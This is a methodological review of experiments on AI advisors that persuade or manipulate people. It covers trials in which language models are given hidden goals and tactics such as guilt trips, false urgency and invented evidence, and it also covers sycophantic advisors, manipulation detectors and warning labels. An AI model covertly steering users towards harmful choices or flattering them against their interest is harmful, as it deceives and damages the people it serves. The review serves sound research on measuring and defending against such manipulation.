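The comparison with no advice is weaker than the comparison between targets because only the targets, A and B, were assigned at random. Greubel and colleagues ran the different kinds of advice one after another on different weekdays, partly because human advisors needed live matching. The groups differed in some background characteristics. Adjusting for these changed the two effects only slightly, to 21.6 and 30.2 points, but could not account for differences the researchers didn't measure. Randomly assigning the kinds of advice on the same days would have been better. Participants also didn't choose a fund before the advice, so the trial cannot show which of them changed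 their minds.

Comparing the AI with human advisors is also difficult because they differ in both how they are labeled and what they say. Participants may have believed the chatbot because it was a machine, or because it wrote better arguments. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving all participants the same messages, but telling some that a person wrote them and others that an AI model did.

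### Comparing conversation with one-sided text

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a different baseline in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their position on a subject from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and then rated their position again. The subject was a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two invented health supplements.

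About a third of participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt ("explicit steering"). Another third talked to the same model, which had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was told not to deceive or invent facts ("non-explicit steering"). The rest turned over information cards on a screen.

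The cards were one-sided too. A participant in the finance study might see three arguments for the risky fund and three against the safe one. The study therefore compares an interactive AI model with biased text, rather than with balanced information or no influence at all. If the AI and the cards move people equally, the comparison will show no difference, even if the AI's effect is large.

The researchers used two measures. For people who began neutral or on the side of the advisor or cards, they measured *belief strengthening*, a move of at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, such as from 60 to 80. For people who began on the opposite side, they measured *belief flips*, which meant crossing the midpoint. This separates people who already agreed from people who changed sides. The thresholds are blunt, since a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a move from 10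 to 45 doesn't count.

The table gives the share of people who showed each change, calculated from the study's counts, with odds ratios in brackets. The odds of a change are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who did not, and the odds ratio is the AI group's odds divided by the card group's odds.

| | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthening | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
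| Policy: flip | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Finance: strengthening | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Finance: flip | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Health: strengthening | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: flip | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |

The odds ratio of 4.76 corresponds to a rise from 17% to 49% in the share of people who changed, so about three times as many people changed, not nearly five.

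One health result was in the opposite direction. People who talked to the AI model without explicit steering were less likely to strengthen their preference than people who read the cards (odds ratio 0.73, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). The health cards imitated reviews by other users and were unusually effective, so the model was compared with a stronger baseline, and the result doesn't show that it put people off the supplement it was promoting. The model may also have been unpersuasive. Participants rated its knowledge 2.8 out of 5 in this condition, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy, and the researchers suspect that its safety training on health topics made it stick closely to its script.

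The strength of the cards also complicates comparisons between topics. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but under explicit steering, a larger share of people strengthened their view in health (59%) than in finance (49%). The odds ratio is far higher in finance mainly because the finance cards had so little effect. A fourth group with neither cards nor AI would have shown how much each moved people.

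The comparison between the two AI groups is easier to interpret because the model, the hidden goal and the length of the task are the same in both, which isolates the effect of the instruction to manipulate. In policy, the instruction made no detectable difference on either measure. It increased strengthening in finance and both measures in health.

### Whether any advisor is neutral

Researchers call an advisor neutral when they have given it no option to promote, but it may still influence people's preferences. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and thought neutrality of effect impossible. Researchers have to measure a neutral advisor's effect even though they can control its aim.

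*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why an AI model cannot be fully neutral about politics. The middle of the political spectrum is itself a position, and silence favours whichever side is already stronger. Models also learn from biased data, and a model that is balanced on average may still lean in a particular conversation. The paper also discusses ways to get closer to neutrality, each with a drawback. A model can refuse to answer, which frustrates users. It can avoid the question by giving related facts, but stating that schools currently get 30% of a budget may sound like an endorsement of 30%. Or it can present every reasonable view, which produces long answers and can make weak positions look as good as strong ones.

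The same choices arise with the pool and the gym. An advisor that refuses to help is close to a no-advice control with irritated participants. One that lists advantages and drawbacks must put something first, so researchers should randomise the order. One that recommends whatever it judges best is not balanced at all if one option is clearly better. When Greubel and colleagues asked their model to identify the better fund for 1,000 randomly drawn amounts, without telling it to promote either, it was right 99% of the time. A neutral advisor in that experiment would have recommended nearly the same funds as an advisor promoting the user's interest. (They do call one version "Chatbot Neutral", but this refers to how they presented it to participants. It still promoted a fund.)

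Many people may change their opinions even when the advisor is neutral. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot. After talking to a balanced chatbot, 31% changed their opinion, compared with 33% for one that agreed with them and 59% for one that disagreed. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it is unknown how many of the 31% would have changed their opinion anyway.

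An early experiment shows how the choice of advisor affects the results. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. In one task, participants played a city mayor and divided money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, before and after consulting the model. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. All four changes differed significantly from those in the neutral group.

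In the other task, participants gave their opinions on obscure topics. On topics that liberals tend to support, such as an old wildlife law, the conservative model reduced support compared with the neutral one, but the liberal model appeared to have no effect because people in the neutral group had also moved in the liberal direction. Suppose support rises by 1 point after a chat with either the neutral or the liberal model, and falls by 0.4 points after a chat with the conservative one. Compared with the neutral model, the liberal model has no effect and the conservative model lowers support by 1.4 points. But compared with people who get no advice and whose views stay the same, the liberal model raises support by 1 point and the conservative model lowers it by 0.4, so the liberal model is more influential.

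The experiment had no group that received no advice, so it cannot show whether the neutral model caused the shift. Most participants began by asking what the topic was, and learning that may have been enough to shift their preferences. A trial with a neutral advisor should include a no-advice group and report the neutral advisor's effect before using that advisor as a baseline for others.

### Whether noticing the bias helps

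Researchers rarely tell participants that an advisor is misaligned, since most real users wouldn't know, but some participants work it out. In the 2024 experiment, 54% of people who talked to a biased model said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the model influenced these people and those who missed the bias.

This is weak evidence that noticing doesn't help. The researchers didn't assign people to notice, and people who notice differ in other ways. For example, a Democrat is probably quicker than a Republican to spot a conservative slant, and her views also have more room to shift toward it. The conversation itself affects who notices, so the comparison is no longer randomized. With around 50 people in each party who noticed, the study could also have missed a substantial difference, as its authors acknowledge.

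Later experiments have tested awareness directly by randomly giving some participants a warning, and the results conflict. Orchinik and Rand told some of their 3,208 participants that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). Also telling participants which way the model would argue made no detectable further difference. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

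By contrast, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that detailed warnings changed what people thought of a sycophantic advisor but did not reliably reduce the effect of its advice. In the fund experiment, telling participants that the bank had a financial interest did not reduce its chatbot's influence either. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Eder et al., 2026) cites three earlier studies in which people knew that a text came from an AI model, was personalised or had a bias, and were still influenced. Two of those findings are compatible with Orchinik and Rand's, because they show only that some effect remained, as it would if a warning halved it.

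The content of the advice may explain part of the conflict. Orchinik and Rand's model mostly argued against what people believed, and a warning gives people a reason to dismiss arguments they already dislike. A sycophantic advisor tells people what they want to hear, so they have less reason to heed the warning. No experiment here tests this explanation, which would require randomising both the warning and whether the advisor agrees with the user.

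Without a warning, many people don't notice that a chatbot is biased. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), fewer than one in four people whose chatbot was promoting sponsored products reported any bias.

### Checking that the advisors behaved as assigned

An advisor instructed to promote the pool may not do so. It may refuse, give in when the user objects, or recommend the gym because the facts favour it. A small effect would then be weak evidence of how persuasive the advisor could be. Researchers can check whether the advisor followed the instruction.

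- **Before the trial, whether the model can do the task.** Greubel and colleagues' 99% result shows that their chatbot could identify the better fund, so its bad advice came from the instruction and not from confusion. For their political models, Fisher and colleagues used a standard questionnaire about political views. The neutral model declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions, compared with 6% for the conservative model and none for the liberal one. Such a test can reveal an obvious lean, but it didn't predict that people would move in the liberal direction after talking to the neutral model.
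- **In the transcripts, what the advisor recommended.** Researchers can count how often each advisor clearly recommended the target, and do the same for the neutral advisor, which should favour neither option more often. They should use the real conversations. Under explicit steering, 30.3% of Gemini's messages to real participants about policy contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 64.5% of its messages to simulated ones.
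- **Whether the automatic coding is reliable.** Most large trials use another AI model to label the transcripts. Greubel and colleagues had two people recheck 5% of the conversations, and they agreed with the model's labels 90% of the time. The model that Akbulut and colleagues used to detect manipulation was 95% accurate on clear cases but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones.
- **What participants perceived.** In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants said whether the chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with them. Most answered as the researchers intended, but fewer did so when the chatbot was meant to disagree, possibly because it was so polite.

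The main analysis should keep all participants in their randomly assigned groups, even when an advisor fails one of these checks during a conversation, because the failure may depend on the participant. If the pool advisor gives in mainly to people who argue hard for the gym, excluding those people removes stubborn gym-lovers from one group and leaves them in the others, which makes the advisor look more persuasive than it was. Researchers can also report the failure rate and, if many advisors failed, fix the instructions and rerun the trial.

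## A trial with neutral and manipulative advisors, step by step

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a trial that used most of the methods described so far. Participants rated several options, talked to a randomly assigned neutral or misaligned advisor, and rated the options again. The trial had no control group without advice, which limits what the results can show.

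The researchers recruited 233 adults through WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, and Prolific, a British platform for paid research participants. About half took part in English and half in Chinese. All the advisors ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### The decisions and the advisors

The researchers randomly assigned 116 participants to financial decisions and 117 to emotional ones. Each participant worked through three scenarios. The financial ones were about buying a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and clothes from an online shop. The emotional ones were about low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

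Each scenario began with an invented user describing her situation and needs and asking for advice. Participants then saw four options in random order. None had a brand name, so participants couldn't favour a brand they knew. The researchers had designed one option to be the best for the user and the other three to harm her in different ways.

| | Financial scenarios | Emotional scenarios |
|---|---|---|
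| Optimal | Meets the user's needs within her budget | Active coping, such as taking specific steps and seeking support |
| Harmful | Suspiciously cheap, pre-order only, with few or no reviews, and probably a scam | Disengagement, such as avoiding or denying the problem |
| Harmful | More features than she asked for, at a price above her budget | Venting without trying to solve the problem |
| Harmful | Cheap at first, with recurring fees that eventually exceed her budget | Self-blame |

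Participants rated all four options on a 10-point scale, talked to their advisor for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. Each participant did this for three scenarios, which produced 699 pairs of ratings.

The neutral advisor's goal was to give the participant unbiased, useful help. The manipulative advisor's goal was to steer her away from the optimal option and towards a target, which was one of the harmful options. It scored 100 points if she chose the target, 50 if she chose another harmful option and 0 if she chose the optimal one. The strategy-equipped advisor had the same goal and scoring, plus a list of eleven manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, including guilt trips, false urgency and invented evidence. All three advisors had the participant's scores on a short personality test, so access to those scores can't explain the differences between the advisors.

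### The results

Sabour and colleagues treated a participant's highest-rated option as her likely choice and sorted each response by how that choice changed. They counted a shift as harmful when she moved from the optimal option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another. A positive shift was usually a move from a harmful option to the optimal one.

| | Neutral | Manipulative | Strategy-equipped |
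|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial** | | | |
| Harmful shift | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Positive shift | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Stayed with the optimal option | 16.7% | 9.6% | 11.4% |
| Stayed with a harmful option | 23.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% |
| **Emotional** | | | |
| Harmful shift | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Positive shift | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Stayed with the optimal option | 37.6% | 25.2% | 26.8% |
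| Stayed with a harmful option | 21.4% | 20.7% | 18.7% |

Compared with the neutral advisor, the manipulative one increased harmful shifts by 33.1 percentage points in financial decisions and 29.5 in emotional ones. The strategy-equipped advisor increased them by 31.3 and 28.7 points.

These figures come from the paper's results section and supplementary tables, where each group's four categories add up to 100%. The abstract gives different figures for the financial decisions, 62.3% for the manipulative advisor and 35.8% for the neutral one. With those, the effect would be 26.5 percentage points instead of 33.1, which is still large.

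The average ratings show the change in more detail. For the neutral group, "target" means the option that the other two advisors were promoting.

| | Neutral | Manipulative | Strategy-equipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: optimal option | 6.22 → 7.22 | 6.41 → 5.81 | 6.49 → 5.15 |
| Financial: target | 5.53 → 5.74 | 5.54 → 7.04 | 5.89 → 7.55 |
| Emotional: optimal option | 7.22 → 8.25 | 6.88 → 6.71 | 7.39 → 7.11 |
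| Emotional: target | 6.11 → 5.82 | 5.75 → 7.19 | 5.99 → 6.61 |

Before the conversation, every group on average preferred the optimal option to the target. In financial decisions, the neutral group preferred it by 0.69 points and the manipulative group by 0.87. After the conversation, this margin grew to 1.48 in the neutral group, while the manipulative group preferred the target by 1.23. Relative to the neutral advisor, the manipulative advisor shifted preferences toward the target by 2.89 points: (−1.23 − 0.87) − (1.48 − 0.69) = −2.89. The strategy-equipped advisor shifted them by 3.79 points. In emotional decisions, the shifts were 2.93 points for the manipulative advisor and 2.22 for the strategy-equipped one.

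### How much of the change was manipulation?

If the trial had included only the manipulative advisor, comparing preferences before and after the conversation would have made it seem responsible for harmful shifts in 61.4% of financial decisions. But 28.3% of responses shifted the same way after a conversation with the neutral advisor, which was meant to help.

Some of these shifts are probably test-retest noise, and the definition of a harmful shift counts most random changes as harmful. If a participant's favourite among the four options changes at random, there are 12 possible switches. Three go from the optimal option to a harmful one, six go from one harmful option to another, and three go from a harmful option to the optimal one. So nine of the 12 count as harmful shifts, including the six between harmful options, which may leave the user no worse off.

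Comparing only people's final ratings avoids this problem. After advice on financial decisions, participants rated the optimal option highest in about 48% of responses in the neutral group, 15% in the manipulative group and 16% in the strategy-equipped group. For emotional decisions, the shares were 66%, 37% and 40%. These figures add the positive shifts to the responses that stayed with the optimal option, and ties for the top rating make them approximate. The gaps between the neutral and manipulative groups are 33 and 29 points, almost the same as for harmful shifts, so the result doesn't depend on how the researchers counted switches between harmful options.

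The missing no-advice control is a more serious problem. The neutral advisor was serving the user, so comparing it with the manipulative one combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice. In the financial scenarios, participants raised their rating of the optimal option by 1.00 point after talking to the neutral advisor and lowered it by 0.60 after talking to the manipulative one, a difference of 1.60. The data can't show how much of that difference was harm, because that depends on how ratings would have changed without advice. If they would have stayed the same, the manipulative advisor lowered them by 0.60 and the neutral advisor raised them by 1.00. If they would have risen by 1.00 just because participants thought about the decision for longer, the neutral advisor had no effect and the manipulative one lowered ratings by the full 1.60.

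The change in the target's rating is easier to interpret. It rose by 1.50 points with the manipulative advisor and by only 0.21 with the neutral one. The rating might still have changed substantially without any advice, but the neutral advisor would then have had to cancel out most of that change.

Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that their neutral advisor may have had its own biases, which they suggest may have contributed to its users' harmful shifts. An ordinary advisor is still the right comparison for judging what a hidden goal adds. The trial gives good evidence that, for GPT-4o in these scenarios, the hidden goal leads users to make worse choices.

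### How firm the conclusions are

The main tests treated a participant's three responses as if they came from three different people, which overstates how precise the results are. If each participant's three responses were identical, the trial would in effect have only one response per person. The 33.1-point difference in financial decisions would then have a standard error of about 10.6 points, and the 29.5-point difference in emotional decisions about 9.7. Both differences would still be about three standard errors from zero. The researchers also fitted a model that accounted for some people being more prone to shift than others, and again found clear effects of both misaligned advisors.

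The researchers disqualified 19 of the 252 people who finished because they hadn't followed the study's guidelines. This could bias the comparison if one advisor led more people to break the rules than another. However, the final groups had 37 to 41 people each, which suggests that the exclusions were fairly even.

Some of the paper's other conclusions have weaker support, including that a hidden objective alone is enough to influence people. The evidence is that giving the manipulative advisor a list of tactics had no added effect. But even without the list, the advisor considered the participant's emotions and the weaknesses associated with her personality before each reply, and then chose a strategy. The comparison therefore tests whether a ready-made list helps a model that already looks for tactics. The comparison is also imprecise, because even if all the responses were independent,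 the results would be compatible with the list increasing harmful financial shifts by about 11 points or reducing them by about 14.

Sabour and colleagues also conclude that people are more susceptible to manipulation in financial decisions than in emotional ones, but chance could explain the difference in susceptibility. The misaligned advisors increased harmful shifts by 33.1 points in financial decisions and 29.5 points in emotional ones. Harmful shifts were more common overall in financial decisions (49.4% across all three advisors, compared with 32.2%), but they were also more common there with the neutral advisor.

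The paper also links harmful shifts to personal traits such as low self-esteem. The researchers tested 27 factors in each kind of decision, for 54 tests in all, and two results were significant at the usual threshold. Chance alone would produce two or three. They also tested only whether people with a given trait make more harmful shifts regardless of advisor, not whether those people respond differently to a misaligned one.

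Participants were choosing for an invented user, so the researchers had partly assigned the preferences they were measuring. This let them call one option optimal, since a tracker above the user's stated budget is a poor choice for her. However, participants who rate such a tracker higher after the conversation may only have changed their minds about what the invented user needs, and might never buy one themselves.

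The researchers acknowledge several limitations. The scenarios were artificial, participants knew they were in an experiment, and their reported preferences may not match what they would do. The researchers also tested only one model and did not check whether the changes lasted.

### Hidden goals that help the user

An advisor can hide its goal and still serve the user. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) separated secrecy from harm in a trial with 1,035 people in the US and the UK. Each participant picked a question they could imagine asking a chatbot, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with one of six versions of GPT-4o, assigned at random.

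| Hidden goal | With the user's personal profile | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Version 1 | Version 3 |
| Prosocial | Version 2 | Version 4 |
| None | Version 5 | Version 6 |

A harmful goal might be to get the user to take bigger financial risks or to depend on the AI model for company. A prosocial goal is to promote the user's wellbeing. Comparing the two shows how the effect of a hidden goal depends on whether it is harmful or prosocial. The versions without a hidden goal show how much people's preferences change after ordinary advice, although, as in the earlier trial, every participant received advice.

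Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Those who asked about investing, for example, rated the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk. This measures a belief rather than a preference. But participants chose questions they might plausibly ask and spoke as themselves, which is closer to ordinary use than having the AI advise an invented user.

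Shen and colleagues also checked whether the advisors had followed their instructions. Two people read 17 conversations and rated how strongly the advisor pursued a hidden goal, from 1 to 5. The average was 4.54 for advisors with a hidden goal and 1.42 for those without one.

Participants whose advisor had a harmful goal were more likely to move towards the harmful belief. The odds ratio was 2.01, which is a smaller increase in probability than the paper's phrase "twice as likely" suggests.

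Across all six groups, ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points, counting movement in either direction. This average includes people who moved away from the advisor's goal and people whose answers varied by chance, so it doesn't measure the effect of the advice. If each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average movement would be about 11 points even if nobody changed their mind.

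The researchers then applied existing automatic tests for manipulation to the transcripts. Of nine scores, only an overall rating of persuasiveness correlated with how much people's preferences changed, and only weakly (0.137). Google DeepMind's researchers had similar trouble predicting people's responses from the tactics in a model's messages. Noise in the ratings would weaken any correlation, so the tests may be somewhat better than they appear here.

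### Why researchers hide the advisor's goal

Sabour and colleagues told participants that the study was about personalised AI help with decisions. Shen and colleagues disclosed a little more in their consent form, which mentioned that the conversation might contain mildly persuasive language and that the researchers would not describe everything until the end. In both trials, people agreed to take part without knowing that their advisor might be working against them.

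The usual justification is that telling them would change the result. Experiments with warnings show how much it can.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,144 Americans to talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that every job an immigrant takes means one less for a citizen. They told the model to argue for the economists' view and to be truthful. Among people who saw no warning, agreement with the rejected belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

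Another group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. They also saw a photo of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, and read about his political donations and statements. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28% less (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The text about training data alone reduced the change by 23%. A general notice that AI systems may be biased had no detectable effect.

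In the transcripts, people who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, so they were still paying attention. Because the model's arguments were truthful, this result shows that a warning can also make people more resistant to good advice.

In Orchinik and Rand's study, a general warning that people can instruct AI models to persuade did roughly halve persuasion. The notice in the ChatGPT experiment instead described bias as a flaw that remains despite developers' efforts to remove it. People may be more wary of an advisor with an agenda than of one that makes mistakes. Testing this would require randomly assigning participants to see one message or the other in the same experiment.

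Pointing out manipulation as it happens can have a larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans sought advice from a model that had a harmful hidden goal and was based on one of the advisors in the six-version trial. About half of them saw a warning after the model's third reply. They also saw labels on manipulative messages and could click on a message to see the tactic and the hidden goal it served. Agreement with the harmful statement rose by 15.3 points without the warning or labels and by 3.3 points with them.

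Ordinary users could not yet get the same protection. The labels came from the advisor's own plan for each reply, and a company with a hidden goal would be unlikely to publish those plans. When Smith and colleagues asked another AI model to identify the tactics from the text alone, its answers barely agreed with those of human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other.

Regression to the mean could distort the percentages from these experiments. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who agreed with a rejected belief, while Smith and colleagues steered people towards topics on which their agreement was low. In both cases, regression to the mean would move ratings in the direction the model was arguing for, with or without a warning. This shift cancels out when one group's change is subtracted from the other's, but not when the reduction is expressed as a percentage. For example,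 if regression to the mean accounted for 3 points of both the 15.3-point change without labels and the 3.3-point change with them, the model itself moved people by 12.3 points without labels and 0.3 with them. The labels would then have removed 98% of its influence, rather than the reported 78%.

Warning people that an AI is biased does not always stop it from influencing them. In a 2026 paper in *Science Advances*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied people who wrote about social issues with an AI assistant that suggested text favouring one side. The writers' own views moved towards that side, even when they were told about the bias before or after writing. People who accept a suggestion put the argument in their own words, or at least under their own name, which may make it harder to dismiss as someone else's opinion.

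In a trial of a misaligned advisor, a consent form that names the hidden goal could therefore remove much of the effect, or very little. Either way, the trial would measure how people respond when they have been warned. Sabour and colleagues gave no such warning in their financial scenarios, and 86.8% of people who talked to the manipulative advisor called it helpful, while only 13.2% mentioned signs of a hidden motive. More may have been suspicious, because the researchers did not ask about motives directly.

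### Protecting participants

If participants don't know the advisor's goal, researchers have to limit the harm the advisor can do. Sabour and colleagues excluded people who reported physical or mental illness, and participants didn't spend real money or get advice about their own problems. Shen and colleagues let people ask about their own concerns but avoided high-stakes subjects such as self-harm.

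These precautions also narrow what the results can show. The trial did not include people with depression, who may be among those most affected by an advisor that recommends self-blame. Hypothetical stakes could also bias the results in either direction. Participants may be careless with an invented user's budget, or they may be less vulnerable to manipulation because the problem is not their own.

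Both teams debriefed participants at the end, telling them what the study was really about. Sabour and colleagues also explained which option was best in each scenario and why the others could be harmful. But neither team asked participants to rate the options or statements again afterward, so the trials can't show whether the debriefing undid the advisor's influence.

Smith and colleagues came closer by asking people to judge the advice again after they learned of the hidden goal. People who had seen no labels during the conversation now thought less of the advice, but they still judged it more favourably than people who had seen the labels. The researchers did not ask again about the belief itself, and the writing-assistant experiment gives reason to doubt that a late explanation will reverse a change of mind.

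Adding a third rating after the debriefing would take little effort. In the financial scenarios with the manipulative advisor, the target's average rating rose from 5.54 to 7.04. A successful debriefing would bring it down to about 5.74, the final average in the neutral group. People who have just heard the right answer may only be repeating it, so the researchers should ask again some days later and offer a further explanation to anyone who still favours the target.

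### An experiment without consent

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes an experiment by University of Zurich researchers on people who did not know they were taking part. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used AI models to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view.

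For each post, the researchers randomly chose one of three kinds of AI comment. Some came from models that had seen only the post. Others came from models that also had the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from her earlier posts. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The three kinds earned deltas 17%, 18% and 9% of the time, respectively, compared with 3% for comments by the forum's human users.

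*Can AI Change Your View?* gives a scientific reason for working this way: paid participants know that researchers are watching them and may behave differently from people arguing on a forum they chose to join. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher read every comment before it went online.

However, the forum's users had not agreed to take part in a study when they invited strangers to challenge their opinions. They had no chance to refuse, and they did not know that an AI model was profiling some of them. The researchers planned to tell the community only after the experiment ended. Participants in the other trials also lacked important information, but they knew that they were in a study and talking to an AI model, and they could leave.

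The experiment was also a weaker test of AI persuasion than its setting suggests. The researchers randomised which kind of AI comment a post received, but not whether it received AI or human comments, so the comparison with 3% could reflect differences between the posts. They also discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts because they were later deleted. If the comments affected which posts were deleted, the results from the remaining 478 are biased.

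A trial with consent could keep much of the realism. Researchers could ask forum users whether they would accept some undisclosed AI comments over the next few months, then randomly choose which of the volunteers' posts receive one. The volunteers would know that they might receive AI comments, but not which comments were written by AI. The posts without an AI comment would provide the missing control group.

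## When prior preferences shape the advice

A person's existing preferences can shape the advice they get in two ways. The advisor may notice which option the person favours and recommend it, or the person may choose whether to ask for advice and whom to ask. In both cases, people tend to agree with their advisors afterwards, even if the advice didn't influence them.

Suppose 100 people have each received a job offer in another city. An AI advisor recommends what they were already inclined to do in 80 cases and the opposite in the other 20. If nobody changes their mind, 80 people agree with the advisor. If the advice persuades half of the 20 who initially disagreed, agreement rises only to 90.

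Now suppose a coin toss decides what the advisor recommends. About 50 people already agree with the recommendation, and the advisor, with the same persuasive power, wins over 25 of the other 50, so agreement is 75%. The sycophantic advisor has the higher agreement rate, even though it changed only 10 minds and this one changed 25.

### An advisor that follows the user

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the opening message to both the ordinary chatbot and the more supportive one usually included the user's leaning, because the suggested text stated it, although participants could edit it. To measure how much the chatbots supported that leaning, the researchers listed 201 considerations for and against the options in the 30 tasks. When people decided how much tedious counting work to take on, for instance, the good hourly pay was a reason to do more and boredom a reason to do less. An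 AI model then marked which considerations the chatbots raised in about 10,000 conversations. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the user's leaning. The figure was 77% for the more supportive chatbot, which was instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning.

Users also affect these percentages. Someone who wants to invest will talk about returns, and any advisor would respond to that. The researchers therefore rated the chatbots' first replies to 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each task. In these replies, the ordinary chatbot was 23.4 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when it supported the user's leaning, compared with 28.7 points over whole conversations, so most of the sycophancy was present before users had added anything.

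The table repeats the earlier results for the ordinary chatbot and adds those for the more supportive one. It shows the change in decisions compared with no chat, in standard deviations.

| | People leaning towards the higher option | People leaning towards the lower option | Change in the gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | −0.113 | +0.103 | −0.216 |
| More supportive chatbot | −0.012 | +0.021 | −0.033 |

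The ordinary chatbot brought the two groups closer together, while the more sycophantic one left the gap about where it would have been without a chat. The difference between the two chatbots, 0.18 standard deviations, is much too large to be due to chance, so the extra sycophancy did have an effect, but it only cancelled the narrowing.

This comparison is valid even though the chatbots adapted to the user, because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random. It measures the effect of consulting a chatbot that behaves this way, sycophancy included, but not the effect of any particular piece of advice, since the user's leaning helped determine what the chatbot wrote. Suppose researchers looked only at people who had a chat and found that those who heard more support for their leaning stuck to it more firmly. The support might have strengthened their resolve, but people who were already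 more resolved might also have prompted the chatbot to support them more.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap because people had already thought of the reasons on their own side, so they learned more from the opposing reasons. In tasks with a right answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a chat, which fits this explanation. People also became more certain of their decisions, but this is weaker evidence, because the more supportive chatbot raised certainty further while apparently improving accuracy less.

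Extra time to think is harder to rule out. People without a chat went straight to their decision, while the others first talked with the chatbot for about three minutes. The researchers point out that the effect depended on what the chatbot wrote and was no larger in tasks that took longer, but thinking time could still explain part of the narrowing. A group that spent three minutes thinking alone would have helped settle the question.

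Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*), found a more worrying effect. As Conlon and Schwardmann describe the study, people who consulted a sycophantic AI model were less willing to repair a past conflict than people who consulted an anti-sycophantic one. This result is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's, because Cheng and colleagues compared two AI models with each other. The sycophantic model may have made people less willing to make up, or the other may have made them more willing. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared only their two chatbots, they too would have reported that sycophancy drives people apart. The subject may also matter, since a quarrel involves a person's self-image, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm there than in their own tasks.

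### Asking only the people who get advice

Cheng and colleagues also reported that AI models are more sycophantic than people. Maier and colleagues object that nearly all the human data came from Reddit, where users expect an argument. Their own donation experiment made a fairer comparison because AI and human advisors discussed the same decision under similar instructions. The AI model still affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. Open challenges were rare from both (0% for AI and 3% for humans). Participants who found their advisor more sycophantic also tended to find it less manipulative, so asking people whether they were manipulated is a poor way to detect an advisor that influences them by agreeing.

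Donations nonetheless did not differ significantly between the groups, although people gave £4.60 less on average after AI advice than with no advice. The AI model suggested a specific sum in 64% of conversations, and its average suggestion was close to that of human advisors. Maier and colleagues attribute this to the model accommodating the user. But the instructions for both the AI and human advisors included an example of someone donating £47, which may also have brought their suggestions closer together.

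Only the people who got advice stated a preference first, so the £4.60 gap between AI advice and no advice includes any effect of naming a sum beforehand. If naming a sum lowers donations by £2, the advice itself lowered them by only £2.60, and if it raises donations by £2, the advice lowered them by £6.60. The comparison between AI and human advice isn't affected, because both of those groups stated a preference first.

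The missing first answers also made the comparison less precise. Among people who got advice, the first amount explained about 69% of the variation in the final amount. If the same had been true in the control group, adjusting for first amounts would have cut the standard error of the £4.60 gap from about £2.90 to £1.60. A gap of that size would then have been unlikely to arise by chance, although the adjustment might also have changed the gap.

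First answers from the control group matter even more when the advisor is sycophantic, because reassurance may work mainly by keeping people from changing their minds. Someone who planned to give £20 might have raised it to £30 after thinking it over, but an advisor tells her that £20 is generous, so she doesn't raise it. Her answers before and after the advice are the same, so researchers can detect the effect only if they know how much people like her change their minds without advice.

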